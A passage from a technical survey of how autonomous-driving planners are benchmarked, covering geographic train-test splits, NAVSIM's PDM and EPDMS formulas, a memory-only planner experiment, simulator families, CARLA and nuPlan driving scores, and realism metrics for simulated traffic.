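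The usual way of comparing splits, testing each version on its own split's test set, would have hidden most of this. When Poh and colleagues did so, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the test sets contain different mixes of scenes.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had found no such effect. They trained DrivoR without data from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIMv2, a later version of NAVSIM that adds rendered views from positions off the recorded path. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 when trained on every city. Leaving two towns out of training for Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, made almost no difference. They concluded that the scores were unlikely to come mainly from remembering locations.

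Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes from the original NAVSIM. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The two studies used different models and different scenes, so they may both be right. Removing a city from training is unlikely to make a model better at driving there, so DrivoR's gain of 3.7 points suggests that chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the 3.4 points it lost in the table.

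Overlap between training and test streets also complicates transfer tests. When a model's home score comes from streets it was trained on, the drop in a new city overstates the effect of changing cities. Fine-tuning on the target city's training scenes may look more effective than it is, because it trains the model on the test streets too.

### What a good transfer result supports

If a planner trained in Boston scores nearly as well in Singapore as one trained in Singapore, on streets absent from both training sets, that is good evidence that its skill does not depend on Boston's streets. The evidence applies only to the road users, time horizon and score in the test, and only to transfer from Boston to Singapore. As with private data, the result should also be reported with a simple rule's score on the same scenes.

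The number of cities matters more than the number of scenes when testing transfer to new cities, because even ten thousand scenes from one city only show how well a model transfers to that city. *Dash2Sim* (2026) covers 17 cities with dashcam videos of roadworks, and training on Los Angeles alone lowered the planning error in most of them. But its 512 test scenes come to about 30 per city, too few to conclude much about any one city. The improvement could also come from training on dashcam images and roadworks, which all the cities share.

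If a model needed fine-tuning on data from a new place to do well there, the result supports a claim about adaptation, not about performance without local training (zero-shot). Fine-tuning can still be useful. In *STEP*, models trained on Argoverse 2 and then on a small part of rounD did about as well as models trained on rounD from scratch, with far less computation. Even a good zero-shot score on recordings does not give a crash rate for the new city, because the model has not driven there.

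### Alpamayo 1.5 in India and Northern Europe

Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end planner, without fine-tuning, on data from places that the popular datasets leave out. They used METEOR, which covers dense and mixed traffic in India, and Seeing Through Fog, which covers bad weather in Northern Europe. They show scenes in which the planner misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users, misinterpreted the scene or handled unpredictable traffic poorly.

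These examples show that the model can make such mistakes, but not how often it makes them. A planner that fails in one scene out of 200 would still produce about ten failures in 2,000 scenes. The examples also do not show that the location caused the mistakes, because the same model may misread some traffic lights in familiar cities, and the weather and cameras differ as well. Yoo and colleagues call the examples qualitative.

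Another test in their paper shows the value of counting correct answers. They took 100 frames from Seeing Through Fog for each combination of four weather conditions and day or night, and asked a general vision-language model to name the weather. It was right in 96% of the frames with dense fog by day and in 9% of those with light fog at night. A similar test of Alpamayo would draw scenes at random from India, Northern Europe and a region it trained on, and people who do not know what data the model trained on would grade every plan.

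## Short simulations started from real recordings

NAVSIM (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used tests of end-to-end planners, simulates four seconds of driving from a real moment in nuPlan's recordings. It scores the result against driving rules, not by how far the plan lies from the human driver's path.

### One frame, one plan, four seconds

The model receives the sensor data from one moment of a real drive, with up to 1.5 seconds of earlier frames, the ego status and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Dauner and colleagues take the command from the lane map, so unlike the nuScenes command, it does not reveal where the human driver went. The model returns one plan for the next four seconds and gets no further input. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan, correcting the car's course ten times a second, while all other road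 users repeat their recorded movements.

Suppose the model plans to slow down behind the cyclist at the junction and wait at the line for the oncoming car. That plan can score well even if the human driver turned at once. The replayed car behind may drive into the waiting ego vehicle, but the scorer does not count a collision against the ego vehicle when it is standing still.

Papers disagree on what to call this test. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes it as a closed-loop simulation, while *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the planner never replans in response to what happens. The simulated car moves, but its movement never affects the model's input, so errors cannot compound. In this respect the test is open-loop.

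### The formula

The scorer computes five parts, each between 0 and 1, and combines them into the PDM Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the vehicle leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
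- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the vehicle would hit something within a short set time by keeping its speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed covers safely in the same scene. It cannot exceed 1.

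The score is named after PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates several candidate paths, rates each with a similar formula and follows the one with the highest rating. PDM-Closed uses the true positions of all road users, which a camera-based model has to work out from images.

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, good progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.917 |
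| Same plan with an at-fault collision | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Same plan, but too close to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| Clean, no progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.583 |

A car that never moves can therefore score higher than one that drives well but follows a cyclist too closely. Dauner and colleagues took the weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition, and found that equal weights would not have changed the top three places in their 2024 competition.

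Papers multiply the score by 100 and average it over all test scenes. The scorer combines the parts within each scene before averaging, so readers cannot calculate a published score from the averages of its parts, as *S2Planner* and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) note. For TransFuser, an established planner that uses cameras and lidar, putting the published averages into the formula gives 80.1, but its true score is 84.0. One reason is that plans that crash often fail the time-to-collision check too. A scene's score cannot fall below zero, but multiplying the averages lowers the result for both failures.

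Most recorded driving is too easy to tell planners apart. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human driver. Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which this simple rule scored above 80, as well as scenes in which the human scored below 80, mainly to exclude labelling errors. On the remaining 12,146 test scenes (navtest), the simple rule scores 20.6 and the human 94.8. A small network that sees only the ego status, the kind of model that rivalled camera-based planners on nuScenes, scores 65.6, far behind TransFuser.

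### Version 2 and its second stage

NAVSIM version 1 always starts the model where a human driver was, so it cannot test whether the model recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) adds a second stage to test this. The two stages make up NAVSIM version 2.

The first stage works much as before, except that other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, as in nuPlan's reactive simulation. For the second stage, Cao and colleagues prepare new camera views before testing any model. They reconstruct each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They then pick starting points around the place the human driver reached after four seconds, spaced every half metre up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road. Each scene gets about 12 such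 views, and the model plans four more seconds from each.

The second-stage score gives more weight to views closer to where the model's first plan ended. A view at distance d from that endpoint gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² = 0.1. If d is in metres, a view half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the endpoint, and a view one metre away counts less than 1% as much. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted second-stage score, so a planner that scores 0.9 and 0.6 in the two stages gets 0.54.

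The extended score, EPDMS, also contains more rules:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against traffic, TLC penalises running a red light, and LK penalises leaving the lane. HC and EC check comfort. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the scorer ignores it when the model breaks the same rule. This avoids penalising a plan that crosses the centre line to pass a parked van when the human driver did the same, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also excuse real mistakes.

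Version 2 was checked against nuPlan's closed-loop simulator by running 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, through both. The correlation between the scores was 0.89, so a straight-line fit explains about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8). With a single stage, the correlation was 0.83 (R² = 0.7). Average displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second nuPlan simulation needs 80.

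This is good evidence that the second stage adds something. However, the planners read true positions from the dataset, so the comparison did not test the rendered images. Cao and colleagues also tried several ways of weighting and combining the stages on these planners and kept those that correlated well, so the correlation might be weaker for new planners. In a separate check of the images, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real first-stage views and 61.0 on rendered ones, a small loss. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

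EPDMS scores now come from two different tests. Cao and colleagues' official leaderboard uses navhard, a set of 450 difficult scenes with both stages. Other papers apply the version 2 formula to the 12,146 scenes of version 1, without a second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) reports an EPDMS of 91.56 on that easier test, far above any score on navhard.

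### Above the human driver

Until 2025, camera-based planners scored well below the human driver's 94.8. By mid-2026 several scored between 93 and 94, ahead of PDM-Closed at 89.1, even though PDM-Closed is given true positions. In September 2026, *DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, reported 95.3 for its larger version, DriveZero-Scale. A month later, *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.5.

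| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | Version 1 (PDMS) | Version 2 (EPDMS, navhard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 | not reported |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 98.9 | 99.5 | 92.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 59.4 |

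The human's perfect safety marks follow from the choice of scenes. If the human fails the time-to-collision check, the scene can score at most 7/12, or 58, so the filter removes it. A collision or driving off the road lowers the score even more. In the remaining scenes, the human loses points almost only for progress. With a progress mark of 0.875 and full marks for the rest, the score is (5 + 2 + 5 × 0.875)/12 = 0.948. To beat the human, a planner has to cover more distance in four seconds without giving up too much safety. DriveZero-Scale does this, with slightly worse marks than the human for collisions, staying on the road and keeping a distance.

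TerraTransfer++ goes further in the same direction. Each scene either passes or fails the time-to-collision check, so a score of 92.2 means it fails in 7.8% of scenes, or roughly 950, nearly three times as many as DriveZero-Scale. It makes up for this with more progress, which has the same weight. Xiong and colleagues list safety margins among its weaknesses.

The gaps between top planners are also small compared with the variation between training runs. When Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a lead of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance unless newer planners vary much less. *S2Planner* notes that version 1 has no standard validation set, so developers must make their own from the training data. For its version 2 scores, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* reports the best evaluation from each training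 run, chosen separately for two test sets, which inflates the scores.

Copying scores between papers also causes errors. Löwens and colleagues give PDM-Closed 89.9 for progress, 86.9 for time to collision and 99.9 for comfort. *DriveZero* gives it 89.9 for time to collision, 86.9 for comfort and 99.9 for progress, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

### Planners trained on the score

Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 competition, extended TransFuser by learning to predict parts of the benchmark's score for many candidate plans. It chose a plan using those predictions and a measure of similarity to human driving. It scored 91.3, compared with about 84 for TransFuser, though it also generated its candidates differently.

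DriveZero works on a similar principle. It starts with a planner called DriveRL, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. DriveRL trained in simulations built from nuPlan recordings and was given the true positions of road users. The camera-based DriveZero then learned to copy DriveRL's paths instead of human ones. It proposes 64 plans, predicts six driving-quality scores for each, and picks the plan with the best predicted total. It learned to predict these scores from examples scored with the benchmark's own rules. DriveZero-Scale also trained on 237,000 simulated scenes with unusual situations, which raised its second-stage score on version 2 from 60.8 to 69.1, while its first-stage score fell from 84.1 to 82.3.

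Other developers use the score directly as a reward. *FlowR2A* builds its training rewards from the PDM Score, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tried EPDMS. Breaking any rule reduces the EPDMS reward to zero, whether the violation is slight or severe, so the model learns little about how to improve. The paper instead treats the rules as separate constraints and aims to satisfy each one 99% of the time. Yu and colleagues sample several plans from their model, check them for collisions and road departures, and train the model to prefer a safe plan over an unsafe one.

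Training this way is reasonable because the rules can rate any path, not only the recorded one, and the test scenes stay separate from the training scenes. But the score is then no longer an independent check on what the planner has learned. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines this problem and shows how closely some training goals resemble the test. For example, Qwen-Drive's reward weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2, while the benchmark weights them at 5, 5 and 2. Qwen-Drive also rewards staying near the recorded path.

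The greatest risk comes from what the formula leaves out. Version 1 has no rule for traffic lights or stop signs, so a planner loses no points for running a red light through an empty junction. It also loses none for braking so hard that the car behind hits the ego vehicle, as long as the braking stays within the comfort limits. Imitation training somewhat discourages both, because human drivers rarely do them, but training only on the version 1 score does not.

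### Driving on memory

Löwens and colleagues tested how much a planner's NAVSIM score depends on seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, with information stored from earlier drives through the same place.

MemoryDrivoR is a version of DrivoR that gets no image of the scene at test time. Instead, it uses records made by running DrivoR's image network on the training drives and storing the output with the car's position and heading. It looks up to ten of these records within 20 metres of its position, at most one from each drive, and learns how each relates to its present position. It also receives the usual ego status. Most of the records come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show the layout of a junction and perhaps that it is usually busy, but not whether a cyclist is there during the test scene.

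| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, one plan per scene | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
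| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, MemoryDrivoR lost only 2.6 points in version 1 and 1.7 in version 2. With just one stored record, it still scored 89.8 in version 1. Replacing the records with a detailed map gave 86.6, so the records seem to contain useful information beyond the road layout.

The ego status partly explains this result. When the human driver was already braking for a red light or a crosswalk, the car's speed and acceleration at the start of the scene reveal it. The memory supplies the crosswalk, and the planner only has to keep braking for four seconds. MemoryDrivoR also drives more cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense, so it has fewer chances to hit anything. Its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0, which lowers its overall score by roughly 1.7 points and accounts for most of the gap, while its collision score fell only from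 99.0 to 98.3. In scenes with a vehicle ahead, where seeing the traffic should matter most, it scored 90.7, compared with 93.4 with cameras.

RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that draw realistic images from recordings. RealEngine gives the clearest evidence about the cause, because it uses NAVSIM scenes and offers both kinds of test. When the planner made one plan per scene, it scored as well with memory as with cameras. When it had to plan repeatedly over the same short period, it scored 16 points lower with memory. After the first step, the ego status comes from the planner's own driving and no longer reflects what the human did. With artificially added road users, the planner scored lower with memory than with neither memory nor cameras. A planner that remembers the road may drive on more confidently into a vehicle it cannot see. These tests are small, with 14 scenes in the basic closed-loop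 test, 21 with added road users and 28 with two copies of the planner.

On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the initial ego status gives the planner no information, and the routes are built around encounters with other traffic. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without breaking a rule. These included all five routes where a car merges from a slip road, which a planner can pass by always slowing down there. Longer drives alone are not enough to separate a planner that relies on memory from one that uses cameras. HUGSIM's drives last up to 56 seconds, but its 87 scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes, and the memory-based planner scored within about four points of the camera-based one.

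A simpler explanation would be that DrivoR memorised the test streets during training. The geographic splits described earlier gave no sign of this for DrivoR's camera version, though Poh and colleagues did find performance losses for other planners. Either way, a geographic split would not remove the weakness that MemoryDrivoR exposes. In a new city, a planner could still get the road layout from its cameras, use the ego status as a hint about braking, and largely ignore the traffic.

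The experiment shows that a planner can score about 91 on version 1 without sensing other road users, but not that camera-based planners ignore them. DrivoR with cameras clearly beat the memory version in almost every closed-loop test, so it must be using some of its camera input.

### The case for keeping the score

NAVSIM is still a much better measure of how well a planner drives than displacement error. Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners through both NAVSIM and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. NAVSIM's PDM Score matched the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score, which is based on displacement and heading errors, within each of the five types of planner tested. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) also report that rankings on NAVSIM largely agree with those on Bench2Drive.

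This agreement is compatible with the memory result. The 151 planners ranged from one that keeps the car at constant speed to strong rule-based systems, and a test can separate good planners from bad ones across that range without separating the best from each other. Correlations among ordinary planners are also weak evidence about a planner that succeeds through a shortcut. MemoryDrivoR scores 91.1 on version 1, ahead of the camera-based planners ReCogDrive (90.8) and AutoVLA (89.1), but on Bench2Drive it scores 34.7, compared with 71.4 for ReCogDrive and 78.8 for AutoVLA.

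## Simulators in which the model drives

On NAVSIM, a planner makes one plan per scene, and a planner that could not see the traffic still scored well. In a full simulator, the model replans every fraction of a second, and each plan changes what it observes next. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of the autonomous driving methods published in 2022 and 2023 used a simulator for training or testing, including more than 70% of the methods for driving decisions.

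### One cycle of the test

The ego vehicle is 30 metres from the junction, behind the cyclist. The simulator first gives the model an observation, either camera images or a map with a list of objects. The model then outputs a plan, such as slowing to the cyclist's speed over the next three seconds.

A controller then turns the start of that plan into steering and braking, and a simplified car model computes where the car ends up. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues also allow "perfect tracking", which moves the car exactly along the plan. They prefer to simulate the steering because a planner could otherwise score points with movements no real car can make.

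Next the simulator moves the cyclist, the oncoming car and all other road users. It then computes what the model would observe from the ego vehicle's new position, either by updating the list or by drawing new images. The cycle repeats until the ego vehicle finishes the route, runs out of time or, in some simulators, hits something.

### Four ways to build the world

Simulators differ mainly in how much of this world comes from real recordings.

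| Family | Streets | Other road users | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine (CARLA, Bench2Drive) | invented | invented, moved by scripts and rules | drawn by the engine |
| Object-level (nuPlan, Waymax) | real maps | real at the start, then replayed or simulated | none |
| Reconstruction (HUGSIM, AlpaSim) | rebuilt from recordings | replayed or inserted | redrawn from recordings |
| Generated (Waymo World Model) | generated, sometimes from a real video | generated | generated |

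In a simulator built on a game engine, designers control the whole scene, so they can send a cyclist across the ego vehicle's path and then repeat the encounter at night or in rain. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 kinds of encounter. It can test whether a camera-based model finishes a route, recovers from its own mistakes and handles situations too dangerous to stage on a public road.

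A CARLA score cannot show whether a model would recognise a real cyclist. Developers usually train their entries on images from CARLA, so the score is evidence about a design and a training method, not about the network that would go into a car. Caesar and colleagues warn that all simulations introduce systematic biases, and Karnchanachari and colleagues add that CARLA's maps and traffic lack realism.

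Object-level simulators start from real traffic on a real map. They do not render images, so they need little compute, but a camera-based model cannot drive in them. nuPlan has camera recordings, but Caesar and colleagues chose not to alter them to match a car that leaves the recorded path. Object-level tests therefore measure decisions made with nearly perfect information about the surroundings.

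Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made their automatic labels worse. They also inferred each traffic light's state from whether vehicles stopped or moved, so they could label only lanes where they had observed traffic. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Waymo's data with a different object-level simulator, GPUDrive. Because of GPUDrive's limitations, they dropped every scene with a traffic light or an overpass, which left about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes.

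These simulators are well suited to controlled experiments, though. Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from the scenes at random, which should make driving easier. Their models drove worse, which suggests they had partly learned to rely on vehicles that were irrelevant to the right decision. Jeon and colleagues also trained small classifiers to extract a model's forecasts of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal activity. In near-collisions, the correct forecast often came too late. The ordinary closed-loop scores had improved steadily with more training data and did not reveal either problem.

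Some simulators generate camera images from reconstructions of real drives. HUGSIM reconstructs drives from nuScenes, Waymo and two other datasets with Gaussian splatting, the technique also used in NAVSIM's second stage, and renders new camera images as the ego vehicle moves. It also inserts cars that stand still, drive ahead of the ego vehicle, approach it, cross its path or steer straight at it. Nvidia's AlpaSim also renders images from real drives.

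According to Look, a HUGSIM run starts at 1 m/s and ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes its route, or after about 100 seconds. The HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average, over all time steps, of a mark for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Because a collision ends the run, much of the penalty for a crash comes from the missing part of the route. A crash near the end should therefore lower the score far less than one at the start.

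In one scenario, a car stands still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's learned planner hits it after four seconds and scores 1 out of 100, while the best of Look's hand-written planners steers around it and scores 99. The two systems differ only in the planning step, as in Look's nuScenes test. Across the 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the hand-written planner finished the route in 31 of the same scenarios. The hand-written planner's average score was 41.8, against 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

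An experiment like this needs both realistic images and a car that can leave the recorded path. It does not measure how often the planner would crash on real roads, because designers chose the encounters, and real drivers rarely steer at other cars on purpose. The reconstruction is most reliable close to the path the cameras took. If a planner swerves far into the opposite lane, the images may be distorted, and the distortion could cause its next mistake.

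A simulator that generates its world does not need a recording of the event it simulates. In February 2026 Waymo adopted its World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Engineers can control how the ego vehicle drives and how the scene is laid out, and they can set conditions such as the weather with written instructions. The model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation, and it produces lidar data. Waymo uses it to simulate situations its cars may never have faced, such as a tornado, an encounter with an elephant or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

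Such a test can show that the driving software does something absurd when an elephant appears. It provides little evidence of how an elephant would react to the car, because few recordings exist to check the simulated elephant against. It also doesn't measure how often the software would fail on ordinary streets. Outsiders cannot run their own planners on the same scenes, just as they cannot with Waymo's private recordings.

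### The driving score in CARLA and Bench2Drive

CARLA's main measure is the driving score. For each route, it multiplies the percentage of the route completed, RC, by a penalty factor p for every infraction, then averages over all n routes:

DS = (1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

*LangProp* (2024), which uses a language model to write driving code, lists the usual penalty factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Driving off the road reduces the completed percentage, and a car that strays more than 30 metres from its route has to stop, according to *SimLingo* (2025).

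Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the model finishes in time without any infraction. Driving score and success rate can rank two planners in opposite orders. A planner that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 and a success rate of 0%, while a planner that drives half the routes perfectly and never moves on the others has a driving score of 50 and a success rate of 50%.

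*PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that because penalties multiply, a model that makes mistakes at a constant rate can lower its score on a long route by driving further. The table shows this for a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route.

| Route completed | Collisions | Driving score | Score with added penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
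| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

The car would score highest by stopping after 40% of the route. The last column uses a different formula, taken from *Safety2Drive* (2025), which adds up the penalties and divides the completed percentage by one plus their sum, with 0.70 for each vehicle collision. Under this formula, driving further always raises the score. The result is also called a "driving score", but the car with one collision and one red-light violation gets 47.6 instead of 42. Because the official score can reward stopping early, *PlanT 2.0* uses a normalised score on its long routes, but it keeps the official one on Bench2Drive, where routes are short.

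CARLA and Bench2Drive also treat slow driving differently. Under CARLA's rules, each failure to keep up with traffic multiplies the score by 0.70, so one failure would turn the 42 into 29.4. Bench2Drive omits this penalty and reports efficiency separately, comparing the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and averaging the results (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Bench2Drive also allows more time per route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that one model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

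A cautious planner gains most from the second set of rules, so a table that mixes the two sets favours entries that used the second. Another variant has no penalty for running a stop sign. *LangProp* uses it on Longest6, a set of long routes with dense traffic, following the benchmark's makers. Scores from CARLA's first and second public leaderboards are not comparable either, according to *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), because the second added harder situations such as car doors opening and emergency vehicles approaching.

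### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan's score resembles the NAVSIM formula, which came later and borrowed from it. Four conditions multiply the result, and a weighted average supplies the rest:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·C) / 16

NC, DAC, TTC and C measure at-fault collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, as in NAVSIM. EP measures progress, here along the human driver's route, and SL measures keeping to the speed limit. DDC falls to 0.5 or 0 when the car drives in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and MP is 0 when the car makes too little progress. The simulator scores each scenario from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over all scenarios. Papers usually multiply this average by 100.

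If the ego vehicle waits for the oncoming car, turns left, covers 80% of the expected distance and gets full marks otherwise, it scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.94. If it cuts the corner through the opposite lane, and its driving direction compliance (DDC) score drops to 0.5, that halves the total to 0.47. A car that never moves scores zero, but would get 0.58 in NAVSIM.

The opposite-lane rule affects real comparisons. Look found that for three of his four ways of choosing speed and position, following the map's route scored better than searching for a path, because the searched paths cut across corners. The formula, like that of NAVSIM version 1, has no term for red lights or stop signs.

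### Replayed, rule-following and learned traffic

The score also depends on how the other cars behave. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes opposite faults in the two common methods of simulating them. Replayed cars are far too aggressive because they never change course for anyone. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating, braking for an ego vehicle that waits too long at the junction even where a real driver might have honked and swerved around it.

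Look's tables show how much this choice matters. Val14 is a widely used set of nuPlan validation scenarios, and Test14-hard contains scenarios that are difficult for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. In each pair of scores, the first is with replayed traffic and the second is with reactive traffic.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
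| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | learned, then rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |
| Look's lattice planner | rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| Look's hybrid A* planner | rules | 81.6 / 84.0 | 65.6 / 72.9 |

Diffusion Planner, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, scores about seven points lower on both Val14 and Test14-hard when the traffic is reactive rather than replayed. On Val14, it is level with the lattice planner in replayed traffic and almost eight points behind it in reactive traffic. On Test14-hard, with both planners unchanged, it leads PDM-Closed by 11 points in replayed traffic but trails it by 6 in reactive traffic.

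One likely reason for the drop is that Diffusion Planner learned from recordings of human drivers, and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the centre of their lane move unlike the cars in those recordings. Visual appearance does not explain it. PDM-Closed has an advantage because it uses the same driver model to generate its candidate paths. Refining Diffusion Planner's paths with hand-written rules removes most of the drop. The reactive test may therefore reward planners that suit one particular traffic model, and the replayed test may reward those that stay close to what the human did. A planner that does well in both tests, like the refined Diffusion Planner, is a safer choice than a planner that leads in only one.

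Learned traffic models are meant to avoid both faults. Models such as SMART divide movement into short pieces, typically half a second long, and predict each road user's next piece from the map and everyone's recent movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. In principle, a simulated driver can then yield, hesitate or refuse to yield about as often as real drivers do.

Learned traffic models also pick up false behaviour from gaps in their training data. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes for an obstacle the recording vehicle's sensors could not see. The recording shows a stop with no visible cause, so a model trained on it learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason. In a planner test, the simulated car ahead might do this at the junction, and the planner would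 have to respond to a stop that did not happen in reality. Wang, Xiang and colleagues cut collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33% by using a second network, trained to spot such behaviour, to choose among the traffic model's possible next movements.

### Measuring whether traffic is realistic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public test of simulated traffic. An entrant gets about one second of a real scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each. The scorer uses those versions to estimate how probable the recorded future was.

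Montali and colleagues measure realism by comparing distributions rather than counting crashes, since traffic that never moves has no crashes. For one car's speed, the scorer builds a histogram of the values from all 32 simulated futures and all time steps. It then looks up the probability of the recorded speed at each step and takes the geometric mean of these probabilities. It does the same for the other features. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 version uses ten: linear and angular speed and acceleration, collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, driving off the road, distance to the road's edge and running red lights. The final score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of the feature scores.

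Even a simulator that reproduced the recorded traffic exactly would not score 1. Suppose a car waits at a light for four seconds and then drives at 10 m/s for another four. If all 32 simulated versions match this, half of the speeds in the histogram are 0 and half are 10 m/s. The recorded speed therefore has a probability of 0.5 at every step, and the speed score is 0.5. Montali and colleagues accepted this because a stricter method would penalise a simulated car for setting off a second late, which is realistic. To find the highest score achievable in practice, they scored the recorded future itself.

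| Entry (2025 version of the score) | Realism |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its speed and heading | 0.3985 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| Recorded future | 0.8330 |

These figures come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). SMART-R1 scores 89% of the way from constant speed to the ceiling. The best 2023 entry reached 82%, on that year's version of the score. Rule-based traffic does worse, with SUMO, a long-established traffic simulator, scoring 0.653 on the 2024 version (*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, 2025). SUMO still takes much less compute to run, and engineers can see why each car did what it did.

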